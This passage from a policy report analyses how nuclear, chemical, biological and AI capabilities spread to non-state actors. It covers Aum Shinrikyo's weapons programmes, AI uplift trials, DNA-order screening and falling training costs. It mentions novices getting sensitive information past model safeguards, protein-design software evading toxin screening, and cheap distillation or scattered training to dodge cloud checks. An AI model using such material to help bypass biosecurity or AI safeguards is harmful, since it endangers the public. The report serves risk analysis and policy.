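The resolution's weak point is enforcement. Each government decides what protection is appropriate, and the committee that reviews national reports, whose mandate runs until November 2032, cannot punish anyone. Standards were still uneven twelve years after the resolution passed. Bunn and colleagues cite a 2016 index of 23 countries with at least a kilogram of nuclear material. In 15 of them, the compilers found no public evidence of rules requiring nuclear sites to protect themselves against cyberattack.

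### A danger averted, or one that was never likely?

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) that, on the path governments were then following, a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. Matthew Bunn, also at Harvard, published a model in 2006 whose illustrative inputs gave a 29 per cent chance of such an attack somewhere in the world over ten years. Bunn and colleagues later put more weight on the consequences than on the odds. He and two co-authors had estimated in 2003 that a ten-kiloton bomb in midtown Manhattan on a working day could kill half a million people. If so, even a low probability of attack would justify extensive security.

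John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks a nuclear attack by terrorists was always close to impossible. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he lists twenty hurdles a group would have to clear, including finding a corrupt insider, avoiding stings, building a device that works and getting it to the target undetected. If the group had an even chance at each, its chance of clearing all twenty would be 0.5^20, or slightly less than one in a million. With a one-in-three chance at each, it would be about one in 3.5 billion. Mueller also doubts that many terrorists want a bomb. In a chapter on nuclear alarmism for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he accuses alarmists of shifting their attention to small countries and tiny groups once war between the big nuclear powers began to look unlikely.

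Mueller's result depends heavily on the inputs. With a 90 per cent chance at each hurdle, the group would succeed about 12 per cent of the time. The hurdles are also related. A group with a good physicist and a well-placed insider has better odds at many of them, while a group that pays for red mercury would probably fail at most of them. The calculation also covers only one attempt, and there could be several. Bunn's 29 per cent has a similar weakness, since it also comes from multiplying guesses.

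How much to spend on preventing nuclear terrorism depends on its probability as well as the number of people it could kill. If an attack would kill half a million people and has a one per cent chance of happening per decade, the expected toll is 5,000 deaths per decade, which would justify large budgets. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is half a death, and the money would save more lives almost anywhere else. The two sides therefore need to agree on a rough probability, but their estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

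Mueller's claim that demand is low is better supported. Aum and al-Qaeda are the only groups known to have made a sustained effort to get nuclear weapons, though Chechen militants have shown signs of interest. At its height Islamic State had more money and territory than al-Qaeda ever did, yet Bunn and colleagues found no public evidence that it had a significant nuclear programme. Low demand means few attempts, but it is less reassuring about any particular attempt, because a group that wants to use a bomb needs only one. Mowatt-Larssen (2006), then the intelligence chief of the US Department of Energy, said that al-Qaeda wanted weapons to use and had no interest in maintaining a stockpile as a state would.

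The absence of an attack does little to decide between the two views. Jenkins and Lauder (2016), in *Nuclear Terrorism, the Last 40 Years*, took opposite sides after four decades without one. A rare event usually doesn't happen, whether or not anyone tries to prevent it. Suppose that the risk without controls is one in 200 a year, and that controls either do nothing or cut it to one in 1,000. The chance of 35 years without an attack is then 84 per cent if controls do nothing and 97 per cent if they work. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should, after 35 years without an attack, put the chance that controls work at only 53.5 per cent.

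The years without an attack count against the highest estimates. If the chance of an attack had been 50 per cent in each decade since 2004, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been only about 22 per cent. Allison could answer that the forecast assumed governments would stay on their existing path, and that they then improved security. That may be true, but the absence of attacks can't confirm it.

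Failed attempts are better evidence because we can see where they stopped. Aum and al-Qaeda both looked for sellers and found refusals, frauds or nothing. Both probably lacked the skill to build a weapon, but neither got far enough for that to be what stopped it. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that the difficulty of getting material stopped groups that had the money and the will to continue.

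### What made denial possible

Governments hold well over a thousand tonnes of highly enriched uranium, but all of it came from plants that terrorists could not build, and it sits in a few dozen countries at most. Nobody can copy fissile material either, so a leak may be dangerous but does not grow. A smuggler who sells a kilogram no longer has it, and the buyer cannot turn it into ten or supply a kilogram to each of a hundred sympathisers.

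Governments with nuclear weapons also had strong reasons not to supply them to terrorists. A Russian official might take a cult's money for a university but still not want the cult to have a warhead that could go off in Moscow or that investigators could trace back to Russia. Governments value the bomb partly because few others have one, so they have reason to keep it even from groups they support.

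Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, finds that several AI governance proposals treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material. The comparison suits chips better than model weights, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, while anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without taking them from the owner.

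## Aum Shinrikyo: chemical and biological weapons without a scarce material

Chemical and biological weapons need no ingredient as scarce as enriched uranium. The chemicals that go into sarin, a nerve agent that can kill within minutes, have industrial uses, and the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism live in soil. Between 1990 and 1995, Aum Shinrikyo tried to make both kinds of weapons and also looked for a nuclear warhead. No other terrorist group is known to have tried as hard. Its experience is the best evidence of what can stop a rich group when governments have no single material to guard.

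Aum began as a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. In 1990 it spent about $7 million on a parliamentary election in which its leader, Asahara, won 1,783 votes. He then set out to hasten the apocalypse he had been predicting. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, drew on interviews and letters from former leaders, some of them on death row. They conclude that the cult had plenty of money and little trouble getting the information and materials it wanted. The police also left it largely alone. They barely investigated even after members murdered a lawyer who was campaigning against the cult, along with his wife and baby son, in 1989 and dropped an Aum badge in the family's flat.

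### Biology fails and chemistry works

Seiichi Endo, a virologist who had left graduate school to join the cult, ran the biological programme. In 1990 he collected soil in northern Japan, hoping to find the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, and the cult brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid in homemade tanks. Members sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody fell ill, not even a member who had slipped into a tank and nearly drowned. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax bacteria, of a strain that laboratories use to make vaccines, from the roof of a building in Tokyo and later from a truck. Neighbours complained about the smell, but there were no known human victims.

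Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, finds more than enough reasons for the failure of the cult's biological weapons. The cult probably never had a dangerous strain. Even with one, it would have struggled to grow it, and if it had managed that, its crude sprayers would still have harmed few people. Asahara, the cult's leader, decided instead that American officials had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

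The chemical programme went much better. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, learned to make sarin mainly from the scientific literature and produced about 30 kilograms in a laboratory. The cult then built a factory designed to make 70 tonnes, and about a hundred members worked on it. The plant had leaks and a serious accident, and it shut in December 1994 without producing sarin on an industrial scale.

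On the night of 27 June 1994, members released sarin from a truck in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a lawsuit against the cult. Seven people died, and an eighth, who never recovered, died in 2008. On 20 March 1995, five members punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo underground trains during the morning rush. That attack killed 13 people, and a fourteenth died in 2020. The usual figure of 6,252 injured covers mostly people who sought compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm.

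Aum's best weapon, sarin, killed about twenty people, far short of mass-casualty harm. The Tokyo attack could have been much worse. The cult had destroyed its purer sarin because it feared a police search, and when it learned in March 1995 that a raid was coming, it made a new batch in two days. That batch was about half as potent as the sarin used in Matsumoto.

Danzig and colleagues infer that even clumsy policing can badly disrupt a weapons programme without deterring the people behind it. In 1990 Aum dismantled its laboratories after the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police could have done more if making nerve gas had been illegal, but Japan did not ban it until April 1995.

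### Skill that documents do not convey

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing a task or watching someone else do it, and that written instructions convey poorly. One example is a technician's ability to see at a glance that a dish of cells is unhealthy. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues argue that making biological weapons takes much more tacit knowledge than making chemical ones. Tsuchiya could work from published papers. Endo also relied on papers, but learning to grow and preserve an unfamiliar microbe is closer to learning a sport or a foreign language. At the report's launch, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

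Secrecy made it harder for Aum to acquire that skill. Instead of advertising for a bacteriologist, as a company would, Aum gave the work to people it already trusted. Endo kept his post through years of failure partly because of his religious rank and successful fundraising. When attacks failed, he blamed the sprayers while others blamed the bacteria, and the cult could not easily ask an outsider who was right. Aum's leaders never found out for certain how potent Endo's products were, whereas a chemist can check a product's purity within an hour or so.

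The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar view by studying governments. Her paper *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) examines past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and finds that gathering the right information and experts did not guarantee a working weapon. Her book of the same name draws on interviews with scientists from both countries. Living organisms react unpredictably to small changes in handling, so a programme depends on people who have worked with them for years and teach one another. She describes developing biological weapons as slow and expensive, with results that rarely met expectations however much a government spent.

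Aum's failure fits this argument but does not prove it. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, agrees that tacit knowledge mattered but considers obtaining a dangerous agent the greatest hurdle. The cult avoided ordering bacteria from a culture collection, a laboratory that stores and supplies microbes, because it feared the police could trace the purchase. Material control, or the fear of it, may therefore have stopped Aum before its lack of skill did. The two obstacles also overlap, since a skilled microbiologist would have had a better chance of finding a dangerous strain in the soil.

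That fear may have been exaggerated. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American white supremacist with laboratory training, ordered plague bacteria by post from a culture collection in Maryland and received them. Congress responded in 1996 with rules on who could ship and receive the most dangerous microbes.

### A state programme and a trained insider

The Soviet Union had the experience that Aum lacked. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. Even so, that experience was hard to transfer between sites. When the programme set up anthrax production at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the staff had written procedures from an older site, but they still needed experienced colleagues from elsewhere and several years of work.

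In April 1979 a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores. At least 66 people died, about three times as many as Aum killed in its sarin attacks. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In the early 1990s a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

A single trained person can also succeed where Aum failed. In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had spent more than twenty years at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland and worked on anthrax vaccines. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later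 found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

If the FBI was right, Ivins, a single employee with almost no budget, made a biological weapon that Aum could not make with millions of dollars. He already had a dangerous strain, proper equipment and long practice. Controls meant to keep outsiders away from microbes do little against someone whose job is to handle them, but few people have such jobs, so it is easier to vet them and to find the culprit after an attack.

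### What AI adds for a beginner

A chatbot can explain a laboratory procedure, answer questions about it and suggest why an experiment went wrong. This makes written knowledge easier to use, but it is unclear whether it can replace practice. Researchers measure how much a model helps, which they call uplift, by comparing people who have a model with people who have only the internet.

The most direct test took place in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no human teacher. Their tasks resembled the steps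 for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

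The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They estimate from the pooled results that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Modest gains could compound over a long project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of four independent steps, the chance of completing all four would almost quadruple. But the researchers estimate that AI multiplied the chance of completing the three core tasks together by only 1.3, so the gains may not compound in this way.

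The results are also some evidence against the claim that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. More than half the internet group learned without a teacher to keep human cells alive, a skill that biologists had expected beginners to find hard. But the participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they did not have to hide what they were doing or combine the tasks into one project.

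Beginners gain far more from AI on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest and no laboratory work. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and beat experts limited to the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90 per cent reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so more practised users might gain more.

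Writing an attack plan falls between answering questions and doing laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study for Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In the biological scenario, they played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts graded the plans without knowing which writers had used a pre-release AI model.

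The model gave no material uplift for biological plans. One panel of experts put the average chance that an AI-assisted biological plan would reach its casualty goal at 2.6 per cent. Only the radiological plans met the study's definition of material uplift, and Amazon then retrained the model and added safeguards until they no longer did. To meet that definition, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. A smaller benefit, or one in only one of those settings, would not have counted. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are predictions.

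Other recent trials are too small to settle much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless test protein, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, compares planning help from the company's new Beam model with help from Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The difference was not statistically significant, and Reflection is still running laboratory trials.

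### Better models and better-trained users

We can learn little from these studies about a group like Aum, which had trained scientists, money and years to learn from mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. AI might also make it easier for a group like Aum to get advice in secret. Endo's colleagues could have asked a downloaded model for a second opinion on a failed experiment without revealing the plot to an outsider, although the model's answer might have been wrong.

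The models in the laboratory trial are also more than a year old. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August 2026, reports that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The company judges that Mythos 5.1, which it offers only to vetted users, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon, but does not think the model can replace the rare experts needed to invent a new one. Anthropic wrote that the earlier Mythos 5 could, without safeguards, significantly help well-resourced attackers.

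These are a developer's judgements about its own product, though a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate this danger. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, finds that Anthropic based its conclusion about new weapons mostly on exercises in which people tried and failed to get expert-level help from the model. The results of such exercises depend heavily on how skilfully those people use the model.

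Researchers disagree about the extent to which better models can make up for a lack of practice. George Mason University (2024) summarises Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI does not remove this barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. The biologists Brent and McKelvey reported in 2025 that models could already guide users through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites their work, along with AI systems that direct robots or coach laboratory staff through smart glasses, but says that none of this research shows anyone making a complete weapon.

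The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. Correct guidance shows that a model can describe the procedure, but a novice at a bench also has to notice when something has gone wrong and describe it accurately. Cameras and robots could narrow the gap between correct guidance and successful lab work, and the best way to measure by how much would be a large laboratory trial with current models and experienced users. Even then, the result might be a poor guide to the number of attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

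### Screening orders for DNA

People who learn from a model still need physical materials. Hong and colleagues gave their participants the DNA they worked with, but someone trying to build a virus would usually have to order it from a company that makes DNA to match a sequence the customer sends. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for anything dangerous. Refusing an order works equally well whether the customer got advice from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook.

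Many of the largest companies have screened voluntarily since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. But screening costs money, so a company that screens carefully can lose business to one that doesn't. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. A May 2025 executive order called for replacing those rules and finding a way to cover buyers without federal funding.

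Tests have found serious gaps in screening. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported an experiment, approved by the FBI, in which they ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. AI can also make screening harder. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that protein-design software could rewrite the genes for known toxins so that screening programs missed many of them. The team worked with the programs' developers on a fix before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

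Screening would not have stopped Aum from digging up soil or Ivins from taking spores from work, and it does not constrain a government that can make its own DNA. It is most useful against outsiders who need a virus they cannot find in nature or steal from a laboratory. A novice with a downloaded model or a small group without a contact in the right laboratory is likely to be in that position. Aum's fear of leaving a trail at a culture collection suggests that such people may avoid a supplier that keeps good records, even one that would have filled the order.

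## Who can train a dangerous model: cost as the line between states and everyone else

Much thinking about AI policy assumes that only governments and large companies can afford to train a frontier model. On this view, terrorists, criminals and individuals depend on the models that those developers publish, rent out or lose to thieves. A group like Aum that wanted an AI model's advice on growing a pathogen would need someone else to have built the model. Training would then be like uranium enrichment for nuclear weapons, an expensive step that outsiders cannot take.

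The argument holds for the newest models, but it is weaker for an ability that stays dangerous over time, because training a model with that ability keeps getting cheaper.

### What frontier training costs

Anyone who knows how much calculation a training run took can estimate its price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

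cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

FLOP (floating-point operations) is the number of arithmetic steps in the training run. Peak speed is the number of these steps a chip can do per second, utilisation is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for most kinds of training, and a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

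Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. At 30 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about 470 million chip-hours and $940 million. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 210,000 chips running day and night. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's own cost estimates up to July 2026. By those estimates, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. They are lower than the $940 million figure partly because they count electricity and wear on the chips instead of a cloud company's rent.

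At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final training runs accounted for only 10 to 23 per cent of spending on computing for research and development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (model-written text used to train other models) and models that were never released.

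Spending has grown since then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build, and the largest known one has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

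No known terrorist group has this much money, and few governments could raise it for a single technology. Cost therefore separates the United States, China and a handful of companies from everyone else.

### Why the line moves

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this example to introduce a simple model of who gets which abilities when. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that its developer spends on training compute:

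p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h gives how many operations a given budget buys, and it rises as chips get cheaper. The function f_a gives the performance those operations produce, and it rises as researchers find better algorithms. On a graph of performance against spending, progress in either shifts the curve up and to the left.

The shift lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also increases the performance that a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. A large investor will therefore reach a given capability first, followed by a medium-sized company and eventually an individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor will have more advanced capabilities.

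Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the cost of training frontier models rises by a factor of 3.5 a year. Suppose that a frontier model costs $1 billion today and that the cost of matching it falls threefold a year. In two years, a new frontier model will cost about $12 billion, while matching today's will cost about $110 million. Far more organisations will then be able to afford today's frontier capabilities, even though the leader will be further ahead.

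Whether this is reassuring depends on what a government is trying to deny. The performance effect helps with Toner's frontier targets, such as keeping the best model from a rival state. With fixed-capability targets, such as keeping expert help with smallpox from novices, the access effect eventually defeats the policy. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She is describing running a model, so a group that had to train its own would wait longer.

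Pilz and colleagues point out that the leader's advantage shrinks in fields where performance has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have improved that accuracy little since. If giving useful advice on a known pathogen has a similar ceiling, smaller developers will eventually catch up completely.

### How long the line holds

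A little arithmetic turns the access effect into a waiting time. Suppose that a model with some dangerous ability first costs C to train, and that the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it costs C/r^t. An actor with a budget of B can afford it once C/r^t has fallen to B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r) years

If C is $1 billion and B is $10 million, the actor waits 4.2 years when r is 3 and 2 years when r is 10. The table gives the wait for other budgets. All the inputs are illustrative.

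| Budget | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| $10 million | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| $10,000 | 16.6 | 10.5 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

The extra wait grows only with the logarithm of the funding gap, so money matters less than one might expect. At r = 10, someone with a thousandth of the group's money waits only three years longer than the group. The wait depends heavily on r, which nobody knows well.

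Many estimates suggest that the computation required for a given level of capability falls about three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that imply a halving every six to eight months, but one of them measures the cost of running a model rather than training it, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection that the cost of training to a given level falls a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. On that trend, matching the best model of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car in 2029.

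Newer estimates are higher. In February 2026 a newsletter from Epoch AI gave a best guess of a factor of 10 a year for better software alone (algorithms and training data), with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. Computing power per dollar has also grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. Combined with a software factor of 10, this gives an overall r of about 15 and cuts the $10 million group's wait to 1.7 years.

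The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. For each level of ability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for reaching that level with the least computation. The median line implies that the computation needed falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gives 60. MIRI forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with a range from 2 to 200.

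The method relies on very few models at each level, and Epoch AI notes that similar exercises have produced factors as absurd as 30,000 a year. Even a factor of 10 a year is hard to believe over long periods. It would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although their designs are not that different. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain came from better data, including text written by stronger models. If so, costs would fall more slowly for a developer with no access to stronger models.

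Algorithmic progress may also favour developers with large budgets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) conclude that such developers benefited much more from new algorithms than small ones did. They trained small language models using the LSTM, a design common before 2017, and the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated this widening gap to the budgets of 2023, they got a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times since 2012, compared with less than 100 times at small scales.

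*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough computing power to use them. An actor who could not buy more chips could then progress only so far, however good the published methods became, and the simple formula would understate how well denying chips works.

However, the "small" training runs in these experiments are far smaller than those a small group could carry out. Gundlach and colleagues see the weakest gains at around 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, and use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the large budget for 2023. By Denain and Wu's formula, eight H800 chips running in a basement for a year would perform about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, and $10 million would rent about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed the level at which the large gains appear. The pattern would therefore hold back small developers only if methods invented since 2023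 pay off at still larger scales. That is possible, especially for the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models, which the study did not cover.

### Cases where the line is hard to draw

Specialised biological models can cost very little to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. At the rates above, that is less than a hundred hours on one chip and about $200. Later biological models have used far more, and predicting a protein's shape is far from enough to make a weapon. But if a model that predicts how a virus attacks its host were dangerous and needed as little compute, cost would never have stopped anyone from training it, though good experimental data might be harder to get than chips.

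Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. An outsider may still avoid most of the cost by starting from a model someone else has trained. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to train smaller models from another Chinese company, Alibaba, a method known as distillation. The version with 32 billion parameters, or weights, answered 62 per cent of a set of hard science questions correctly, against 72 per cent for R1. Epoch AI estimates that this kind of distillation needs around four billion tokens, or fragments of words, of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a 32-billion-parameter model would need about 700 chip-hours, or $1,400, plus the cost of producing the text.

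Distillation has limits. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, got only 34 per cent, and Epoch AI doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. A student model that does well on a few tests may do badly on others. But these limits matter less to a terrorist who wants help with one kind of task, because distillation saves the most money on narrow abilities.

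Renting chips makes it cheaper for a developer to start from nothing. MiniMax rents all the computing it uses for research and spent $141 million on it in a year. Its rival Z.ai, which also relies mainly on rented chips, spent $216 million. Both built competitive models without buying a giant cluster. A group with $10 million could rent about 2,300 chips for three months, enough for slightly more computation than the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1. In early 2025, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests.

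A cloud company can ask who its customers are and refuse to rent to them. Kembery worries that developers will avoid this check by spreading training across many small sites, which regulators would find harder to detect than one large data centre. This is difficult to do well because the chips must keep exchanging results, and connections between sites are much slower than those inside one building. Pilz and colleagues point out that coordinating more and more chips is a serious engineering problem even in a single cluster. Smaller training runs ease both problems, so scattered training will become more practical as the cost of reaching a given capability falls.

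Cost does not clearly separate rich criminal groups from poor states, because either might be able to afford the training. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, more than ten times MiniMax's yearly bill for research computing. Sanctions and American chip controls make it difficult for North Korea to spend that money on a computing cluster. A cartel could more easily rent chips through a respectable-looking company but, unlike a state, would have to hide its research from the police for years.

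### Staff, data and secrecy

A developer needs researchers as well as chips. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, and those at DeepSeek perhaps $100,000 to $200,000. A large criminal organisation could match these salaries, but it would have to persuade people with excellent lawful job offers to join a conspiracy and, like Aum, would struggle to recruit openly.

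AI developers no longer publish much of what their staff know. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues write that such knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change companies. Rivals can sometimes work it out independently. After DeepMind announced its improved AlphaFold 2, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months from limited public information. Those academics could discuss their failures openly with colleagues, which a secret project could not do.

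A newcomer also has to pay for experiments and mistakes before the final run. If a whole project costs ten times as much as its final run, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, then C in the formula should be ten times higher. That adds 2.1 years to the wait when r is 3 and one year when r is 10. A follower should need fewer experiments because the leaders have already shown what works. MiniMax fits this idea, having spent 23 per cent of its research computing budget on final runs compared with OpenAI's 10 per cent, but Z.ai doesn't, having spent 12 per cent.

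Training data is another expense. Developers once relied on raw text from the web, but they now filter it heavily, add synthetic data and pay specialists to write examples. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Someone who wants only one dangerous skill could manage with much less, though responsible suppliers may refuse to sell the relevant examples.

Because of all these obstacles, a secret group would have to wait longer than the table shows. The estimates of r track the most efficient developers in the world at each date, and a group of beginners would not be among them. No one knows how much longer such a group would need.

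### When someone else publishes the weights

A criminal with $141 million has little reason to repeat MiniMax's work, because MiniMax publishes many of its models for anyone to download. If an actor could train a model with the dangerous ability t years after the original, and an open-weight model with that ability appears after L years, the actor waits the smaller of t and L. An actor with no money for training waits L years.

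At present L is usually smaller. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months overall, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts their lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. These models may need expensive servers, but the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025).

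Training would beat a one-year lag only if the cost fell from C to B within a year, which requires r to be greater than C/B. For the billion-dollar model and the group with $10 million, the cost would have to fall more than a hundredfold in a year, well above Epoch AI's range. Using models is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance on several tests fell by a factor of five to ten a year.

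Training capacity therefore separates states and large companies from non-state actors only while a dangerous ability requires a very large general-purpose model and everyone who has such a model keeps control of it. Under those conditions, a group with $10 million might wait two to four years for that ability, or longer if it had to work in secret, and an individual with $10,000 might wait five to ten. A single developer can end the wait much sooner by publishing comparable weights or failing to guard them. The number of models whose weights could be published or stolen is growing. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

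## US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI development by restricting its supply of advanced chips. This is the longest and largest attempt so far to deny AI to a rival state. The controls depend on the fact that few companies can make such chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use for training. TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, can build. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require an export licence even for chips made in a foreign factory, if the factory used American technology.

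### From the first ban to the rule on rented chips

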